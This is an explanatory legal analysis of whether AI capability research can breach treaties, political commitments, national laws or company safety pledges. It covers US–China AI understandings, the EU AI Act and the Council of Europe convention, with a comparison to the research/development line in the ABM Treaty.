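# Can AI capability research breach agreed safety or non-proliferation limits?

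## What would it mean for research to breach a limit?

Arms control agreements restrict what states may build, keep, pass on or use. Governments, companies and researchers have begun to adopt or propose comparable limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can write software, work through scientific problems or carry out long tasks with little supervision. A developer makes such a system in a training run, a large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on real numbers.

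Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Whether it can breach an agreed limit before anybody has sold or misused anything depends on who made the limit, whom it binds and which part of the work its wording covers.

### Four kinds of limit

A binding treaty is the strongest kind of limit. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title, so an "accord" or a "memorandum" can be a treaty. A state that breaches a treaty must stop and repair the injury, and an injured state may respond with countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps meant to push the wrongdoer back into compliance. If the breach is "material" (a repudiation of the treaty, or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose),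 the other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. Article 60 also lets a single party suspend the treaty for itself if another party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it could under an agreement between rivals not to build something.

A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal obligation, such as a declaration at the close of a summit. If a state breaks one, other governments can protest, stop cooperating or drop their own promises, but they cannot claim reparation, because there has been no legal breach. The line between treaties and such promises is unclear, and the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, is now working on it. Its special rapporteur proposed six draft conclusions in 2025, and on 5 June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee introduced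 five that the committee had provisionally adopted (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). In the opening text, which the legal research centre ICLRC reproduces, the rapporteur states that the conclusions are not intended to be prescriptive and do not affect the binding force of treaties. A state can also bind itself legally without another state's signature, as France did when it undertook by a unilateral act to end its atmospheric nuclear tests.

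A government's law or export control binds the people and firms under its jurisdiction. Breaking it can lead to a fine, the loss of a licence or prosecution. A firm that ships restricted chips without a licence breaks its own country's law, but that alone does not breach a treaty, because the law is not an agreement with another country.

A company pledge, such as a promise to withhold any model that passes a certain danger level, is weaker still because the company can usually change it. The penalty for breaking it is mostly lost reputation, unless a contract or statute includes the promise. International law adds little protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duties to regulate AI, concludes that human rights law binds states but does not currently require private firms to take precautions against AI as an existential threat.

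### The conditions for a breach

The standard account of wrongdoing by states is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them in December 2001, but international courts have drawn on them since the drafting stage. They set out the general rules of state responsibility and leave the content of each obligation to the treaty concerned. A state breaches a treaty only if it is a party to the treaty, the obligation is in force at the time, the conduct does not conform to what the wording requires, and the conduct is the state's own.

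Whether research breaches a limit can depend on when it takes place. In the 1850s an umpire judged British seizures of American slave ships. He held Britain responsible for the early ones, which took place while the slave trade was still lawful, but not for the later ones. By the same rule, training a model before an AI treaty enters into force would not breach that treaty. Keeping the model afterwards might breach it if the treaty forbids possession, because a wrongful situation that persists counts as a breach for as long as the obligation binds the state. A treaty creates no obligations for states that never joined unless they consent.

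The complaining state does not have to show damage or bad intent unless the treaty makes either one part of the breach. An experiment that hurts nobody can therefore be a breach. A state also cannot excuse a breach by showing that its own law allowed or even required the experiment.

A state can rely on the distinction between preparing an act and committing it. In the leading case, Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory between November 1991 and October 1992 to divert the Danube, contrary to an agreement with Hungary. The International Court of Justice held that the breach came only with the actual diversion, since until then Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the scheme. The International Law Commission states the general rule that preparatory conduct is not itself a breach so long as it does not "predetermine the final decision to be taken". Much research is preparation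 in this sense, so if a treaty forbids only the deployment of a system, the experiments that make the system possible will normally be lawful. A treaty has to prohibit earlier steps expressly if it is to cover them, as the Genocide Convention does with conspiracy and attempt.

### Whose act is it?

Attribution is the most troublesome condition for AI, because private companies do so much of the research. A state is responsible for its own organs, from ministries to municipal offices, so the work of a defence ministry's laboratory is the state's work. This is true even if software carried out the individual step. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) makes this point about cyberattacks, and it would apply equally to automated experiments.

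International law does not normally treat private conduct as the conduct of the state. It does so if the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, and the test for control is strict. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels the United States had financed and equipped, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute all of the rebels' acts to the United States. It required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with a different legal question.

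State ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's either. In one arbitration, the tribunal did not treat a state-owned oil company's seizure of property as the state's act because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. By these standards, a research grant, a supply of cheap computing power or a block of shares would not make a laboratory's work the government's, but a ministry's contract ordering a specific, forbidden training run probably would. A government can also make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it, though congratulating the researchers does not count as adoption.

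A treaty that covered only what states themselves do would miss most AI research. Drafters can close this gap by also requiring states to control what private people do, as in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that each party must take the measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A state that fails to do so is responsible for that failure, not for the laboratory's experiment. Similarly, a host state is not responsible for a mob that storms an embassy, but it is responsible if it did not take the necessary steps to protect the building.

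The International Law Commission regards most duties to prevent as duties of best effort, which require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee that the event will never occur. According to the University of Bradford's *National Implementation*, the European Union has suggested a stricter reading of Article IV, under which the state must also succeed in preventing the event. If a company secretly runs forbidden research despite a sound law and competent inspectors, the state is in breach only on the stricter reading. The timing of a breach also depends on the duty. A state that never passes the law it promised is in breach as soon as the law is due, whereas a failure to prevent becomes a breach only when the event happens.

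### Reading the words

Whether an experiment falls under a treaty depends on what the treaty's terms mean, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret them. Article 26 makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the terms, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties and later practice that shows a shared understanding, and they must give a word a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows them to use the negotiating record and similar material to confirm the resulting meaning, or to settle it if it is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd.

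Suppose a treaty forbids states to "develop" AI systems above some level of ability but doesn't define the word. An engineer who builds and tests a prototype of such a system is developing it in any ordinary sense. A mathematician who proves a theorem about how networks learn probably isn't, though a reader who stresses the treaty's purpose could argue otherwise. If all the parties openly fund such theorems for ten years and treat them as permitted, their practice supports the narrow reading. Interpreters can use the treaty's purpose to choose between meanings that the words can bear, but not to add a prohibition that the parties left out. A discovery may therefore defeat a limit's purpose without breaching its wording.

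### Five steps, and what a limit can forbid

AI work proceeds in stages. It usually begins with an idea, such as a guess that ordering the training data differently would save computation. An experiment tests the guess on small models. If the guess holds up, a full training run produces a new set of weights. The developer then deploys the model internally, using it for its own work, including further research. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service or as weights to download. The developer can publish the method at any point after the experiment, with or without releasing a model.

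Limits differ just as much in what they forbid. The treaties on germ weapons include most of the variety, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* shows. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons. The 1972 convention added bans on developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining them, and its Article III banned transferring them to anyone or helping others make them. AI proposals often add a limit on a capability, such as skill at cyberattack above a tested level. This kind of limit needs careful drafting. A capability is a property of a model, not an action, so the rule has to apply to an action such as training, keeping, using or releasing a model that has the capability.

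A finding cannot itself breach a limit. International law compares a state's acts and omissions with its obligations, and learning that a method works is neither an act nor an omission. Researchers also cannot choose what they find, because they run experiments to see what happens. A limit can forbid the work that leads to a finding, or govern what people do with the finding afterwards, including failing to make a required report. A ban on research must therefore describe kinds of work before anyone knows which of them will matter.

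### One discovery under six rules

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to cut the computation for training tenfold, so a model that used to need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP now needs 5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory trains that model, uses it internally, publishes the method and then releases the weights for anyone to download. Suppose also that two limits apply. The first is a compute threshold, a rule that applies above a set amount of training computation, in this case 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory's experiments are far below that size. The second is a capability threshold, which forbids training, using or releasing a model that tests above a set level, and this model does.

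| Rule | Experiments | Training run | Internal use | Publishing the method | Releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use (cyberattack) | no | no | only if the laboratory attacks someone | no | no |
| Rule on release | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Compute threshold | no | no | no | no | no |
| Capability threshold | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ban on transfer | no | no | no | if it covers know-how | yes |
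| Ban on research | yes | if training counts as research | no | if it covers publication | no |

The idea has no column because none of the six rules covers ideas. Only the ban on research covers the experiments that produced the saving. The compute threshold catches nothing, because the new version of the model uses half the permitted amount, whereas the old version would have used five times the limit. The training run can be found to breach the capability threshold only after it has started, because the laboratory learns what the model can do by testing it during or after training.

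The consequences of a "yes" in the table also depend on the kind of limit. If a laboratory puts weights online against its own pledge, it loses some trust. If the release violates a national statute, the laboratory may face a penalty. If the release goes against a political commitment between governments, the laboratory has broken nothing, and its government may at most have to explain the release. An international breach is possible only under a treaty, and the government is then responsible, either because the laboratory acted on its instructions or because the government failed in a duty to prevent the release.

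The International Law Commission notes in a footnote that when a state has promised to prevent certain information from being published, publication may defeat the whole purpose of the obligation, so the breach need not be a continuing one. A state that had promised to keep the tenfold method secret and let it become public would still owe reparation, but it would have no ongoing breach to stop.

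## Do any agreements now in force limit AI research?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have reached several understandings about AI since 2024, but none of them restricts research. Some companies have promised more, including to stop developing a model in extreme cases. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the European Union's AI Act exclude most research, although the Act requires developers to notify the authorities of very large training runs.

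### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). According to the White House, they also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The statement is a political commitment by two governments. Its main clause covers the decision to use a weapon, not the research that comes before it. An army laboratory could build a system that selects nuclear targets and test it in simulations for years without breaching the statement, as long as a person still decides whether to launch. The added phrase does cover research, because it concerns developing the technology, but "prudent and responsible" is too vague a standard for a government to clearly breach.

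### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their last official talks on AI under Biden in May 2024. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). They settled more of the details when Xi visited Washington in September 2026.

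The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November 2026. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

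The Chinese government instead said, in an account War on the Rocks also quotes, that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI "must be kept under human control". The last phrase is the strongest in either account, but it does not specify who must do what, so a government could interpret it as ruling out almost any experiment with autonomous systems or none at all.

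The American text makes firm promises only to talk and to set up a line of communication. A government that refused to attend the dialogue would break a political commitment, but a laboratory in either country could train a much more capable model without breaching the agreement. War on the Rocks likewise says that the measures would not restrain innovation in either country and have no means of enforcement or verification. It therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate in a crisis, rather than as arms control.

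The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1987 agreement created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. None of these measures limited what either side's weapons laboratories could work on. Governments can also easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had agreed to provide under the Vienna Document, a European military transparency arrangement.

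The incident channel could still affect research in one way. If a model caused serious harm during a test, the other government might expect a warning, although Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. This expectation would apply after an experiment had gone wrong, so it would not restrict the experiment itself.

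Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November 2026. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his remarks.

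Testing is part of research, so this is the closest the two governments have come to discussing how laboratories should work. But Bessent was only describing what he expected the governments to discuss. He announced no duty to test models, share the results or hold back models that did badly, and no commitment to slow development. Ten days later he was still arguing that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

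Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Before leaving for China, Bessent said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Korea Times had earlier interpreted the fact sheet's deadline as referring to the leaders' meeting there. The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI, but the NPR and Reuters reports of the trip mention no separate session of officials and give no agenda or conclusions for the dialogue.

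### The Shenzhen understanding

The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent described it in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said the leaders want a person to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and do not want the technology to be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

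These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of flight path, whereas "major" operations might exclude a single missile strike. Being "involved" could mean giving the order, approving a machine's plan or watching a screen. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

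No common text exists to settle these questions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). On AI, the Chinese record is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to that report, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a broader aim than Bessent's, and it does not mention military operations.

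In all of these versions, the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. A contractor that builds and tests a system able to launch a major attack by itself is only preparing for the conduct that the leaders ruled out, and preparation would not normally breach even a binding treaty.

Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had made a potentially wider agreement, to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to VOA, Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The guardrails may eventually include a limit on research, but so far they have no terms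 that anyone could breach.

### Could an informal understanding be binding?

A signed document can bind governments even if it doesn't look like a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement. The minutes listed commitments the governments had accepted, and the court gave this more weight than the document's form or what Bahrain's minister later said he had intended.

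An international agreement can be binding without being written. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to written agreements, but its Article 3 preserves any legal force that unwritten ones have. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance by its foreign minister, who had told a Danish diplomat that Norway would not make difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland.

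The US–China understandings look weak beside these cases. For September 2026 there are two separate public accounts, which are worded differently and mostly describe talking. For Shenzhen there is Bessent's summary to a television audience. The Norwegian minister, by contrast, was answering a specific request from another government on a matter within his responsibility. Even if a court found an obligation, it would have to work out what the obligation covered, and what Bessent described concerns launching military operations, so research would remain unrestricted.

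The United States restricts Chinese AI research in practice, but through its own law. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. This is a unilateral rule, like the June 2026 export control on Anthropic's models. It can make a large training run in China slower or more expensive, but a Chinese laboratory that completes the run on domestic chips breaks no agreement with the United States.

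### What companies have promised

The most direct promise about research comes from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Sixteen developers initially signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China. The commitments cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones.

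Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where it could not keep the model below those thresholds.

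The word "develop" makes this promise a limit on research. If a company concludes that no available safeguard would keep a model's risk within bounds, it should stop the training run or not begin it. A promise that covered only deployment would let the company finish training a dangerous model as long as it didn't deploy it. The promise would not normally cover small experiments that reveal a better training method, since they neither produce a frontier model nor carry the risks of one.

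However, the company makes every judgment on which the promise depends. It chooses the threshold, although the commitments encourage it to consult outsiders such as its home government. It also estimates the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Two companies whose models could both break into well-defended networks, for example, could reach opposite conclusions about whether to continue, and both could claim to have kept the promise. If a signatory ignored its own threshold, neither a competitor nor a government could sue it based on the commitments alone.

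A company can change a limit it has set for itself, as Anthropic did with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy links the safeguards Anthropic must have in place to the dangerous abilities of its models. The first version, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

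A training run that the old policy would have stopped may therefore comply with the new one, even though the model and its dangers are the same. The company didn't need anyone else's consent to change its policy, whereas changing a treaty normally requires the consent of the other members. The company's reason for the change has some merit, because if only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead and the danger may not fall at all. But a limit on research would matter most when competition is closest, and the same reasoning makes a single company's promise least dependable then.

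The rewrite also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy" a model if no safeguard could bring its risk below their threshold, with no exception for a close competitor. If Anthropic judged that a model met that condition, continuing because a rival was near would be hard to reconcile with the promise. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each company define an intolerable risk, and that a risk may be tolerable if a rival would create it anyway. Either way, changing the policy did not in itself break the promise, and the question of a breach would arise only with an actual model.

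The newest company promise is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement under which firms adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

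The Accord's reported terms cover how a company supervises itself. They set no maximum size for a training run and do not rule out any line of research. An auditor could still affect research indirectly, for example by finding that a company had run a dangerous experiment without the approval its own rules required. The company would then have departed from the Accord, but only because it had departed from its internal controls. How much the Accord restrains research therefore depends on what each company writes into those controls.

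### A treaty that leaves research out

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first treaty devoted to AI that is intended to be legally binding. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and non-European countries may also join the convention. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It did not have enough ratifications by mid-2025. In the meantime, a state that has signed but not ratified has only a lighter duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

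Later ratifications would change little for research, because Article 3 of the convention excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". The convention still covers "testing or similar activities" if a developer carries them out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a university writes software to rank job applicants and tests it on invented applications, the exclusion covers that work. If the university lets an employer use the unfinished software to reject real people, the exception applies, because the trial can affect their rights even though the system is not on sale. The same reasoning could cover a trial of a surveillance system on a real crowd. A breakthrough in training methods that researchers test only on their own computers would still be excluded, however powerful the resulting models.

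Where the exception applies, the research falls under the convention's general duties, which require a state to have measures for identifying and reducing risks and to give affected people a remedy. These duties do not amount to a ban on the research. Under Article 16, states must also consider whether a moratorium or ban is needed, but only for certain "uses" of AI.

One small duty still applies to research despite the exclusion. Under Article 25, states are to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have "arisen in research contexts". A party might therefore be expected to tell others about a danger that a laboratory had discovered, but the convention would not require it to stop the laboratory's work.

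Article 3 also excludes national defence from the convention. The US–China understandings address military use but contain nothing specific about how laboratories develop AI systems. Neither the convention nor the understandings therefore cover research for a military AI system.

### What the EU's AI Act excludes

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is binding law that applies directly to companies and public bodies, including foreign companies that supply AI systems or models in the EU. A company's violation of the Act does not put its home government in breach of any agreement.

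Two provisions of the Act protect research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a model built only to help physicists analyse experiments stays outside the Act even once they start using it. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A company developing a commercial chatbot can therefore rely on Article 2(8) until launch, although it could not rely on Article 2(6), because science is not the chatbot's sole purpose.

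Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes testing in a laboratory or simulation from the Act. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside such a setting. The Council of Europe convention makes a similar distinction, but bases it on a test's potential effect on rights rather than on where the test happens.

Even the Act's bans do not cover research. Article 5 prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems for certain practices. These include some forms of social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour and the rating leads to unjustified treatment. The article does not prohibit building a prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

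### The duty to report a large training run

The Act nonetheless requires companies to tell the European Commission about some models before they are finished. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having "systemic risk", meaning its failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capabilities condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

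Under the last phrase, the duty to notify can arise during development. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will last 90 days at a constant speed. The run will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on day 30. The company knows this from its plan, so the two weeks start when it settles the plan, possibly before training begins. If they started only when the run passed the threshold, the notice would be due on day 44. The reason for the earlier start, according to the Act's preamble, is that developers allocate computing power well in advance and can know before training ends that a model will qualify.

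This seems to conflict with Article 2(8). A company might argue that it owes no notice during training because the Act does not apply to development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show how the provisions can fit together. The Commission regards a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main computation that gives a model its general abilities. It expects a provider to estimate the total computation before starting that run and to notify if the estimate passes the threshold.

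On this approach, Article 2(8) leaves the company free to do the research, and Article 52 requires it to report one fact about a model it intends to supply. It can start the training run without permission and without waiting for a reply. Failing to notify violates the Act, but the training run itself remains lawful.

The intention to supply the model matters because of the Act's definitions. A "provider" of a general-purpose model is someone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On the plain wording, a laboratory that trained an enormous model as an experiment, with no plan to offer it to anyone in the EU, would not have to give notice until it decided to launch the model there.

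The other duties for models with systemic risk are harder to reconcile with the exclusion in Article 2(8). Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, keep them secure, report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from "development". The Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout a model's life, which it considers to begin with pre-training. A company could object that the Commission is using guidance to regulate development work that Article 2(8) excludes. The Commission could answer that a rule written specifically for the most powerful models should prevail over a general exclusion, and that risks from development would otherwise go unassessed until the model was on sale. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

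The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These restrictions concern a model's availability on the market, so the Commission could keep a model from European customers while its developer continued to study and improve it elsewhere.

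### Legal force and reach compared

The binding texts mostly exclude research, while the text that covers it most directly is voluntary.

| Instrument | Legal force | Reach over research |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Political commitment by two governments | No limit; a general call for prudence in developing military AI |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment by two governments | No limit; officials expect to discuss how to test models |
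| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Unwritten political commitment, as Bessent described it | No limit; covers major military operations |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary promise by companies | Yes, in extreme cases: no development if risks stay above the company's own threshold |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary promise by six companies | No reported limit; auditors and internal controls may affect research indirectly |
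| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | One company's policy, which it can change | No longer an unconditional pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |
| Council of Europe convention (opened for signature 2024) | Treaty; binds states that ratify it, once in force | Excluded, except testing that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law for companies and public bodies | Excluded before launch, except real-world testing; providers must report models above 10²⁵ FLOP |

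## How have weapons treaties separated research from forbidden work?

Weapons treaties have seldom banned research outright. Their drafters have usually separated it from forbidden work by drawing the line at a stage that other countries can observe, by asking what the work is for, or by listing particular activities. Governments have since made each kind of line harder to maintain, sometimes by working as close to it as their lawyers considered legal.

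### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, and it entered into force that October. It prohibited both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range ballistic missiles. De Tar (1988) explains in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that neither side would attack first while the other could still destroy it in return, and that a working shield would have removed this deterrent. The treaty allowed each country two small defensive sites with 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

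Article V was stricter. In the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side commits not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Such defences need little ground preparation, so a country that had finished developing them might have spread them across its territory before its rival could respond. But the treaty allowed either side to develop and test fixed, land-based defences at agreed ranges with no more than fifteen launchers.

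None of these provisions restricts research, so it mattered where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that development in the treaty's sense started when engineers took a prototype or "breadboard model" out of the laboratory for field testing. A breadboard model is a rough assembly of a device's parts, built to see whether they work together. Under this definition, a physicist could fire a laser at a piece of missile casing on a laboratory bench as research, but engineers could not mount a working version of that laser on an aircraft and aim it at a missile in flight, because that would be developing and testing an air-based defence, which the treaty forbade.

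The negotiators drew the line at field testing because each government could see the other doing it. Both sides checked compliance with reconnaissance satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means". Satellites could photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory, so a government that obeyed a ban on laboratory work would have had no way to catch the other breaking it. Both governments also wanted to keep studying missile defence, and the United States had a secret research programme on ground-based lasers.

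The two sides never wrote this definition into the treaty. The Soviet negotiators accepted the American account implicitly, and nobody sought a formal agreed text. The boundary was unclear even in Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, from a think tank that supported missile defence, mentions testimony suggesting a looser view, that development was allowed up to the point of deployment.

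### The Standing Consultative Commission

The treaty's drafters expected disagreements, so Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with them. Each of the two governments appointed a commissioner, and the commission met every spring and autumn. Either side could ask privately about a suspicious activity, and the two could agree on what an unclear term meant, but the commission could not rule that either side had broken the treaty.

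The commission worked best on narrow technical questions. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing ordinary air defences "in an ABM mode", but did not define the phrase. In the 1970s the United States noticed Soviet air-defence radars operating at a missile-defence test range during tests. American representatives raised the matter in the commission, and the Soviet Union soon stopped. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of the phrase.

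A dispute over a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk took much longer to resolve. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a national defence. In 1983 the United States announced that it had detected a very large one under construction far from the border. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The building was still an empty shell. Large radars take years to build, so American satellites found the violation long before the radar could have worked, whereas a government hiding forbidden laboratory work would have given no comparable warning.

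### The "broad" reading of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a nationwide missile shield, which the treaty prohibited. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and other devices that might one day operate from orbit. Article V appeared to allow that work only inside the laboratory.

On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty permitted developing and testing defences based on "new physical concepts" and prohibited only their deployment (Harbour, 1989, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). The announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz and alarmed Congress and America's allies. Eight days later, Shultz said that the new reading was "fully justified" but that the government would keep running the Strategic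 Defense Initiative under the restrictive one.

The timing was odd, since no SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, suggests that the Defense Department wanted to stop Reagan from promising Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their coming summit that he would confine SDI to research. He also notes that the administration announced its reading unilaterally. It had apparently made no progress on SDI in private talks with the Soviet Union.

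The legal argument depended on the wording of Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated the list as part of the definition, so that an ABM system meant a defence made from the kinds of component that existed in 1972. A laser in orbit is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so on his reading Article V did not cover it.

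Sofaer found support in Agreed Statement D, which the heads of the two delegations initialled alongside the treaty. It provides that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", the parties will discuss specific limits on them. He reasoned that drafters who expected such systems must have allowed people to create them. He also argued that the statement would be redundant if the treaty already covered new technologies, because Article III banned the deployment of any ABM system it did not expressly permit. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* made a similar case, calling the text at best ambiguous and pointing out that the treaty deals with advanced technologies differently from traditional ones.

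Defenders of the narrow reading started with the treaty's grammar. Harbour observes that the comma before "currently consisting of" introduces a phrase that adds information without restricting what came before it. On this reading, an ABM system is any system for countering strategic ballistic missiles, and the list describes what such systems contained in 1972. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, argued that the word "currently" would be unnecessary unless the parties expected the components to change.

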